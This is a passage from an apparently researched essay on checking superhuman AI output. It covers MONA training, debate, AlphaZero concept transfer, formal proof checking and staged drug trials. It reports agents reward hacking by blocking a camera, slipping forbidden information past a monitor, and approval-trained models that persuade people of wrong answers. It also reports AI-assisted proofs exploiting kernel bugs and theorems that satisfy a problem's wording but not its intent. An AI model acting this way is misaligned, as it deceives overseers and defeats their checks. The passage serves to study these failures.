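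In a further test, MONA training removed the habit from an agent that always blocked the camera at the start. This is good evidence that the method changes what training rewards, and doesn't just prevent the agent from finding the trick by chance.

A third experiment, in which a model could slip forbidden information past a monitor, also favored MONA. But the cheating came back when the researchers based approval on how a fixed copy of the model completed the task. Approval has to depend on whether the action seems good beforehand, because even a simulated result can restore the incentive to cheat. A fourth experiment, with agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never settled on the collusion the researchers had expected.

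### When the overseer is only a model

The approval in the camera experiment was exact because the grid was small enough for the researchers to solve completely, which nobody can do for a real task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried a more realistic overseer made of two small classifiers. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behavior, the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the difference between them.

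| Training | Intended behavior | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with exact approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with a learned overseer, best run | 11.9% | 0% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, which Heath checked but did not reproduce from scratch. The last row comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, whereas the original runs had about a million. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to hack it, so the zero in the last row may reflect poor training rather than good oversight. Longer training could raise the 11.9% or bring the hacking back.

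### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano described the idea behind MONA earlier, in a 2014 essay on "approval-directed agents". Such an agent predicts how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating, rather than pursuing a goal in the usual sense.

Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in response to the danger of giving an agent the wrong goal. An agent that pursues a goal has a reason to resist correction, because correction would interfere with that goal. An approval-directed agent would resist only if it predicted that the overseer would approve of resisting, which is unlikely.

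Farquhar and colleagues describe their method, MONA, as a formal, testable version of a similar aim. They also cite Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that a system trained to look only one step ahead might still learn to plan within its own reasoning. They accept that MONA offers no guarantee against this. It removes training's incentive for multi-step hacks, but a system could still carry one out for some other reason.

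### The price of move 37

A MONA system can do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action equals the true result to expect if an expert took over immediately afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that in every situation s,

V_MONA(s) ≥ V_expert(s),

where V is the expected total reward. The system picks the best available action every time, while the expert sometimes picks a worse one.

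But a MONA system probably wouldn't find move 37. The researchers call this "difficult, if not impossible", since people didn't foresee what the move would accomplish. In Go, every reward before the end of the game is zero, so until then the overseer's forecast is the only signal. If the overseer puts Black's chances of winning at 45% after move 37 and 50% after an ordinary move, training favors the ordinary move, even if move 37 would have won every game.

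In 2025 they thought this drawback was too great for the systems of the time, because people could probably still detect and fix those systems' reward hacking. They wanted the method to be ready for systems that hack rewards in ways people can't detect.

The overseer can take time to decide during training. The forecast could come from a prediction market or from a team that spends weeks on each question, and a panel of Go professionals with a month to study move 37 might well have approved it. But each way of strengthening the forecast tends to weaken the protection against actions that exploit flaws in the score. Traders in a prediction market might notice that an action will exploit such a flaw and bid it up for that reason, without the overseer learning why. In the extreme case, an overseer could wait to see what happens and pass the result on as approval, which is ordinary reinforcement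 learning. That would be fine for Go, where the score is right, but not for tasks where the score has flaws.

Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. MONA keeps the system within those strategies. The opposite approach is to expand what experts can understand until it includes moves like move 37.

### Letting two systems argue

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one way to do this in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever one the judge believes. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, which would make honest argument the winning strategy.

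Suppose one system rates move 37 as good for Black and the other rates it as losing. The second system gives a reply meant to refute the move, the first answers, and they continue until the board is full and the judge can count the territory. The judge has followed only one line of perhaps 200 moves, out of an astronomical number of possible lines. If both systems are strong, that line is a fair test, because each could use its moves to expose the other's mistakes.

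This debate is a game of Go, but debates about other questions can work similarly. One system makes a broad claim, the other attacks its weakest part, and they keep narrowing the dispute until it concerns something the judge can check, such as whether a number appears in a laboratory report.

Irving and colleagues compared this to results in the theory of computation. A judge with limited time and one untrusted adviser can settle any question whose answer has a short, checkable proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take far too long to run. The theory assumes that the debaters are perfect and the judge makes no mistakes, which isn't true in practice.

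A dishonest debater can also hide an error by splitting a false claim into, say, 1,000 steps that each look right. The honest debater may be sure that some step is wrong but unable to say which, and a judge who checks one step at random has only a small chance of finding the flaw.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a form of debate that partly solves this. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and argue about it. The estimator only needs probabilities that the prover can't show to be mistaken, so it doesn't have to find the hidden flaw. The researchers prove that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided that the main claim isn't too sensitive to small changes in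 those probabilities.

That condition excludes many long arguments. If 1,000 independent steps are each 99.9% likely to be right, the whole chain has a 37% chance of being sound. Raising the figure for each step to 99.99%, a difference hardly anyone could detect in a single step, raises that chance to 90%.

The experiments are encouraging for some kinds of question. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker language models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges find the truth. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when the judge couldn't see the relevant text, but the results were mixed when the judge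 had all the information and lacked only ability.

Move 37 belongs to the second kind. The commentators could see the same board as AlphaGo but lacked the skill to read it.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

People can also try to learn the skill. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that human play lacks, then taught them to some of the world's best players. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

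The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, represented by a long list of numbers, v. They ran AlphaZero's search from a position and compared the line of play it chose with worse lines it had considered. Write z⁺ₜ for the network's activity at move t of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for its activity at the same point of a worse one. They looked for a v that satisfied

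v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

at every move, so that whatever v measures is more present throughout the better plan. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Among the possible solutions, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which makes most of the entries zero and removes irrelevant details. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because such positions probably involve ideas the program learned late.

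Most of the resulting concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them by trying to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

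They then checked for novelty by trying to rebuild each concept from patterns of activity that occur in human games, and again from patterns that occur in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the original concepts survived both filters. (A concept missing from human games isn't necessarily unknown to humans, who may have considered the idea and rejected it.)

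Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
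| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move slightly weakened Black's king, which later let White give up the queen and come out ahead. Without that weakness, White would have been losing. Chess players know all these elements but rarely combine them like this.

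Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, because it had only four participants and the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have just learned to expect strange moves, though the researchers think this matters less for players who constantly look for unobvious moves. The student programs had a comparison group that trained on random positions, but the grandmasters did not, so nobody knows how much they would have gained from studying any 12 of AlphaZero's surprising moves.

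### How Go players changed after 2016

The history of Go since AlphaGo is a much larger test of whether experts can learn from a stronger program. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analyzes 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions had barely changed for decades, but it improved after 2016. Moves that nobody had played before in the same position also became more common, came earlier in the game, and were more often good.

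Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, looked more closely at when the improvement began. For each of 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, they calculated

Δ = V(after the program's move) − V(after the player's move),

where V is a strong program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. The average move cost 3.5 percentage points, though half of all moves cost less than 1.7.

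The players didn't improve much in the year and a half after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, when they could see only AlphaGo's moves. They improved after October 2017, when free programs appeared that anyone could run at home. For any move, these programs showed the estimated chance of winning and the moves predicted to follow. Shin and colleagues conclude that the players improved because they could see the programs' reasoning and not only their moves.

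This may be right, but the free programs also let players study their own games and practice against a superhuman opponent at any hour. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe a natural experiment in which Korean players who had no access to the new programs during their army service did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This is strong evidence that access to the programs caused the improvement, but it doesn't show how much came from the programs' reasoning and how much from practice.

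The effect was also modest. According to another study that Bilalić and colleagues summarize, the average decision improved by about two percentage points in just under two years and then leveled off. Younger players gained the most. Bilalić and colleagues themselves analyzed 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found that the arrival of neural-network programs made no significant difference to the best of them. Perhaps little was left to gain, because chess players had been training with superhuman programs since the early 2000s.

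*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) measures how much the mix of first and second moves changed from year to year in 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024. The yearly change peaked in 2018, then fell back to its level from before AlphaGo. Players of the AI era created no new family of openings, whereas those of the early twentieth century created several.

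The measure compares each year with the one before, so a low value means that change has slowed, not that players have returned to the old ways. They may well have kept what they learned in 2018. The two findings are also compatible because they concern different parts of the game. Professionals could play many new moves within openings that have been familiar for a century. Beheim points out that programs with no human training data mostly prefer the same families of openings, which suggests that humans had already got the broad outlines right.

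In Brinkmann and colleagues' laboratory chains, an algorithm's solution appeared once and its benefit soon disappeared. Go players could return to the program every day, which may be why they kept more of the benefit. But they also needed free tools, a perfectly scored game and about two years, so their example is little help to someone who has to approve a strange action the same day.

### Is a convincing explanation evidence?

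A faster option is to have the system explain itself. As with any other check, the value of an explanation depends on how often the system could give an equally convincing one for a bad action. Suppose again that 2% of proposals are good. If the system can explain 90% of its good proposals convincingly and 30% of its bad ones, a convincing explanation raises the chance that a proposal is good from 2% to about 6%. If training then makes its explanations better across the board, and the second figure rises to 85%, the chance falls back to about 2%, and the explanations become almost useless as a check.

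Rewarding a system for approval may well have this effect. Farquhar and colleagues note that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. Letting it argue for its action beforehand doesn't undermine the protection against multi-step hacks, but it can make hacks within a single step more likely. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval, and the models became better at convincing people without becoming better at the tasks. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems.

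Hearing the other side doesn't always help. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer to questions about a text they hadn't read in full. The arguments did not make people more accurate, but short extracts from the text did, presumably because people could draw their own conclusions from them. Khan's more successful debates lasted several rounds and let judges see which quotations were genuine.

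Experts can be persuaded by very little. Beheim reports that Go Seigen, one of the strongest Go players of the twentieth century, criticized one eighth move in 1996. The move had been growing in popularity and had a respectable record of wins, but professionals soon stopped playing it.

An explanation is more useful if it makes predictions that people can test. The free Go programs were useful partly because a player who doubted a recommendation could try another move and see the reply. A doctor can check a sepsis system's prediction that a patient will respond within an hour more easily than its description of the biology of shock. The lack of a good explanation is only weak evidence against an action, because AlphaGo played move 37 without giving one.

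Being able to apply an idea to new cases doesn't prove that the idea is right. In the chess study, a puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, so the scores measured agreement with AlphaZero. Agreeing with AlphaZero is close to playing well, because AlphaZero has shown its strength in actual games. But KataGo consistently misjudged how safe cyclic groups are. Researchers using the same method could probably have found that mistaken idea inside the network, taught it to a weaker program, confirmed that it was missing from human games, and taught it to four Go professionals. The professionals' scores on the next set of puzzles would probably have gone up.

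## Checking a new result by proof or computation

Some new results take much less effort to check than to find, so anyone can check them without trusting the system that found them or relying on a persuasive explanation.

### Easy to check, hard to find

Suppose someone wants the factors of 1,022,117. If they divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, the first 168 fail before 1,009 works. Someone who already has the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, can confirm it with one multiplication. If the number is 600 digits long and is the product of two large primes, a laptop can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer find the factors in a lifetime.

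Multiplying the factors checks them equally well whether they came from an expert, an AI or a lucky guess. In the earlier example, only 27% of the proposals that passed the imperfect check were good. Multiplication rules out every wrong pair, so any pair that passes is right, however rare right pairs are and however hard an optimizer searches.

The most famous open question about this gap is P versus NP. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) states the question informally as whether computers can efficiently compute everything they can efficiently verify. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

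Many good answers can't be checked quickly, though. To prove that move 37 wins, someone would need a winning response to each of White's possible replies, then to each reply after that, until the end of the game. A claim that something exists is usually much easier to check, because a single example proves it.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture was about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches a tiny volume at each point. If the determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, the map never flattens anything, so two points very close together can't land on the same spot. The conjecture was that two points far apart can't either.

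In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on social media. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. The map turns x, y and z into

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and u and v take only a few more lines to work out. The determinant is tedious to compute by hand but easy for a computer. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short code that verifies the counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample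 to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

Finding the map was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in a post on his blog What's new, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map's three polynomials have degree up to seven, so by his formula the determinant could have contained 1,329 terms besides the constant (the post prints 1,299), and all of them had to cancel. Together the polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each, so trying maps at random would almost certainly have failed.

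Mathematicians later found a more natural explanation. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, so it splits into a linear and a quadratic part in three different ways. These correspond to the three points that the map sends to the same point. Nobody needed this explanation to accept the result. An overseer asked to approve the map in advance, as in the previous section, would have had little reason to think it promising, but the arithmetic made that judgment unnecessary.

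The counterexample settles the question for lists of three or more numbers. For lists of two, the conjecture is still open.

### What a proof checker does

A single example can't show that a claim is true in every case. That takes a proof, and people can be slow and unreliable at checking proofs.

The sum of two even numbers is even, because if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). In a formal proof, each step also names the rule that permits it, such as the distributive law for the last equality, and a program checks that the rule applies. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The most popular program for this among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its main library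 contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use.

A Lean file keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof. De Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* gives a tiny example, where the challenge is to prove that 37 is less than a number called "large", with both the number and the proof left blank. A solver might fill in 38 and a one-word proof. A tool called Comparator then checks whether the solution meets the challenge.

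Lean's kernel, a small trusted core, checks the proof itself. It should reject a bad step however unreliable the AI that wrote the proof and the tools that helped it are. A proof that no mathematician would have thought of gets exactly the same check as one from a textbook. For this kind of result, there is no need to limit how far the system strays from expert behavior.

People don't have to understand the whole proof to check it, either. According to de Moura, Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, still had "some small lingering doubts" about a proof he had spent much of 2019 on. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean with only minor corrections, without fully understanding it.

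Writing formal proofs used to be slow. Hales says that one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Checking a proof that long also takes effort. In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes running out of memory during the check and declining to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

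### A proof that no method exists

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s, need this kind of checking. For a two-by-two grid of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, both are sums of about 2.4 quintillion products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs only a few thousand multiplications. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, but that didn't prove that none existed.

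Scott Aaronson reports in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a result about the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers, on November 23, 2026. The result is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Both companies also released versions of the proofs for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

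The theorem rules out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has imagined, so its support has to come from the proof. No list of points could have confirmed it, although three points were enough for the Jacobian map. Someone who wants to know what the Lean version establishes can start by reading its definitions of the permanent and of a permitted calculation, which is a much smaller job than checking the proof.

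### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug, and a slightly outdated version of Nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it because of a different bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that developers had a fix an hour after someone isolated and reported the problem.

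This is a small version of the KataGo problem. A bug that would almost never affect a proof written in good faith can matter a lot if a powerful system is searching for anything the kernel will accept. The two checkers had unrelated bugs, but the false proof used both.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who works on proof assistants, used the episode to question the value of independent checkers. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that the original kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialized in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that Nanoda caught all of them. That is a decent reply, though the mistakes were found in a deliberate search and were not false theorems that someone had already believed.

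By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof of its own consistency, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof rules out programming mistakes in that kernel but not in the software that compiles and runs it. A translation of the kernel into another programming language helps, because the same bug is unlikely to be in both languages' software. People still have to trust the set theory that the proof assumes and the official kernel, which checked the proof. This leaves some room for error, but far less than a panel of AI judges with the same habits would.

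### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect proof-checking kernel can confirm only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody still has to judge whether that statement means what people think it means.

Xena Project gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns powers n of at least 3, and someone might write it in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". This statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would soon show up, since no correct kernel would accept a proof of the false statement.

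A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) presents a deliberately flawed version that looks similar but uses a subtraction that stops at zero. Under that rule, 6 − 20 is 0, so 3 + 3 counts as equal to 20, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the statement for every even number from 6 up. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true. Of the 999,998 even numbers tested, 3 and 3 gave the correct sum only for 6.

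A Lean expert could quickly spot either mistake in a short statement, but some statements depend on many definitions. An AI system from the company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Xena Project, understanding what it proves requires reading definitions that fill about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

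Xena Project considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That makes sense here, because a mistake in the definition of one of these groups would probably make the statement false and therefore impossible to prove. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the fake Goldbach conjecture, where the mistake made the proof possible.

Even a statement that experts wrote carefully can allow more than they intended. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a million-dollar prize problem is to determine whether they can "blow up", giving infinite speed at some point. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that they can. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort used roughly 10,000 AI agents and cost millions of dollars.

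The proof relies on an external force, designed very precisely to make the fluid blow up. The official problem statement from 2000 allows such a force, but most experts were interested in fluids without one. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who agrees that the prize problem is settled but says "the most important problem is unsolved". Three other mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't work without the force.

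The theorem is real, and Hales lists it among the major results that now have formal proofs. Nobody was deceived about what it says. But the case resembles reward hacking, because a system searching for anything that satisfied the official wording found a solution most experts hadn't been looking for. If this can happen with a famous problem that specialists had studied for 26 years, it can surely happen with a goal that someone wrote quickly.

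### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

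The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on its construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch he suspects there are more errors.

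Around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn ones did not. This is only weak evidence that the code filters out errors. All three were withdrawn because of one error, and since about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, that error would have landed among them more than half the time by chance. A better reason to expect the code to catch errors is that a wrong sign in a formal proof normally makes some later step fail, and the kernel then rejects the proof.

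That protection covers only what the code states. Xena Project counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

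Claims that go further than their formal proofs may be common. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied four questions from Xena Project to the 26 Lean files behind its own website: whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts it. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

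The written argument can also differ from the formal one. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the chatbot to write the same argument in Lean. It corrected the factors and returned a valid proof, so Lean accepted the theorem although the written proof was wrong.

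Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives, or rates of change, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. The difference matters mostly to people who want to learn from the paper or reuse one of its intermediate results, because they must rely on ordinary human review for any step that appears only in the written version.

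### The HAWK signature scheme

Experts can sometimes confirm a result quickly without a formal proof. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to confirm who sent a file, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. This took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK was not yet in use, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

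Strength here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving the strength of a key that should take 2^128 steps to break leaves 2^64 steps, about 18 quintillion times fewer. Experts can test a claim like this by following the mathematics and counting the steps, which is much easier than thinking of the attack. The two years of review had been weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because reviewers can miss an attack that exists.

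Confirming that an attack works doesn't settle whether anyone should use it. To approve an action, people need to know what effects it would have and whether they want them.

### Proofs about actions

Proof can check software as well as pure mathematics. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean and then proved the new version correct for every possible input, whereas a test suite can try only some. But the proof depends on what "correct" means. If it meant only that decompressing a file returns the original, a program that left every file unchanged would pass, even though it compressed nothing.

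*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world. In its framework, a world-model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world-model is right, a verifier then proves either that the system meets the specification or that the probability of harm is below some limit.

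Suppose a warehouse robot travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and brakes at a rate a. Its stopping distance is

vt + v²/(2a).

A robot that travels at no more than 2 meters per second, reacts within half a second and brakes at 1 meter per second squared can stop within 3 meters. If its sensors detect people 5 meters away, its designers can prove that it will never hit someone standing in its path. The proof covers every route, including those no human driver would choose, so the designers could let the robot plan any route as long as it obeys the speed limit.

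The objection is that nobody has proved the world-model or the specification. If the floor is wet and braking falls to 0.4, the robot needs 6 meters and hits the person, even though the proof is correct. The model also leaves out people who walk toward the robot. And a specification that only forbids the robot to touch anyone would let it knock a shelf onto someone. Andrew Dickson made a broader version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs apply to symbols and that the physical world is too complicated for symbols to describe accurately enough.

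Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the model, but the model needn't be exact. It can allow for uncertainty, much as the pessimistic agent keeps several world-models. If the designers assume only that braking is at least 0.4, the same calculation gives a speed limit of about 1.8 meters per second, so driving about a tenth slower keeps the robot safe on wet floors. The robot can also compare the model's predictions with its sensor readings and stop when they disagree. Because the assumptions are written down, a safety engineer can ask about wet floors before the robot moves, whereas the assumptions in a neural network are much harder to examine.

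This reply is convincing for braking distances, which engineers understand well and can measure, but less so for a system that runs a hospital or advises millions of people. The model would be enormous, so AI would probably have to write much of it and people would have to check it. Yet even in group theory, where mathematicians agree on what the words mean, people apparently didn't fully check 5,600 lines of definitions. A successful proof wouldn't be much reassurance about the model either, because a system under pressure to prove its plan safe might do so most easily with a model that leaves out the danger.

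The gap is even wider for a new drug, because nobody can yet model the human body accurately enough to prove what an untried molecule will do in it. A looser model that allowed for everything we don't know would rule out almost every drug.

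## Testing new drugs and designs in stages

Drug developers find out in stages what a new molecule does. They start with a computer model, move on to cells and animals, then to a small group of people, and only then to everyone who might benefit. Each stage puts more at risk than the one before, and only candidates that pass go on to the next. This lets people try something unprecedented while limiting how much they can lose at once.

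Each stage needs a stopping rule, which sets in advance the results that will end the test. The rules below are examples.

| Stage | What a bad candidate costs | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Computer time | Drop the molecule if its predicted chance of poisoning human cells is above 50% |
| Laboratory | Materials, animals | Drop it if it doesn't stop the bacteria at the highest dose tested |
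| Small trial | Harm to a few volunteers | Stop if two of the first ten patients have serious liver damage |
| Wider use | Harm to many people | Withdraw it if more than 1 patient in 1,000 has serious liver damage |

The rule for the small trial works well against common harms. If the drug damages the liver in half of all patients, the rule stops the trial 99% of the time. That falls to 62% if the drug harms one patient in five, and to 9% if it harms one in 20.

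Stages also lose good candidates. If each of the first three stages passes 90% of the good ones, only 73% get through all three.

### From 36 million molecules to seven antibiotics

Halicin was an early success, in 2020. Researchers trained a neural network on measurements of how well 2,335 compounds stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, according to *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*. The network then searched libraries of known molecules and picked out halicin, an existing drug that was found to kill many kinds of bacteria. *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* adds that the researchers also screened 107 million other compounds and found eight more antibacterial ones, two of them powerful against many species.

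Halicin's structure is very different from that of conventional antibiotics. However, *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that halicin shares one chemical feature with two older antibiotics: a nitro group attached to a ring of atoms.

Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025), in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, used AI to design molecules that were in no chemical library. Neural networks trained on laboratory tests of about 39,000 compounds predicted whether a molecule would work as an antibiotic. One design program made small changes to a molecule, such as adding or removing atoms, and kept the versions with the best predictions. Another, trained on over a million known compounds, built whole molecules.

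For gonorrhea, the programs started from a promising fragment that the researchers had picked from about 46 million. In the most productive attempt for *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections, the programs designed freely.

To ensure that candidates were novel, the researchers compared each one with 559 known antibacterial compounds. For each pair, they divided the number of structural features the two molecules shared by the number that appeared in either, and they rejected the candidate if any result reached 0.5. This rule is roughly the opposite of a KL penalty, and it makes sense here because bacteria have evolved resistance to the existing drugs, so resembling one is a disadvantage.

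| Stage | Gonorrhea | *S. aureus* |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules generated | 7,455,880 | 29,014,974 |
| Left after computer filters | 963 | 4,831 |
| Shortlisted | 80 | 90 |
| Made and tested | 2 | 22 |
| Active against the bacteria | 1 | 6 |
| Tested in infected mice | 1 | 1 |

The computer filters removed most of the candidates, keeping about 1 molecule in 7,700 for gonorrhea and 1 in 6,000 for *S. aureus*. The next big loss for gonorrhea came at synthesis, before the molecules could be tested on bacteria. Chemists tried to make 27 of the 80 on the shortlist and succeeded with two, so nobody knows whether any of the other 78 would be excellent antibiotics.

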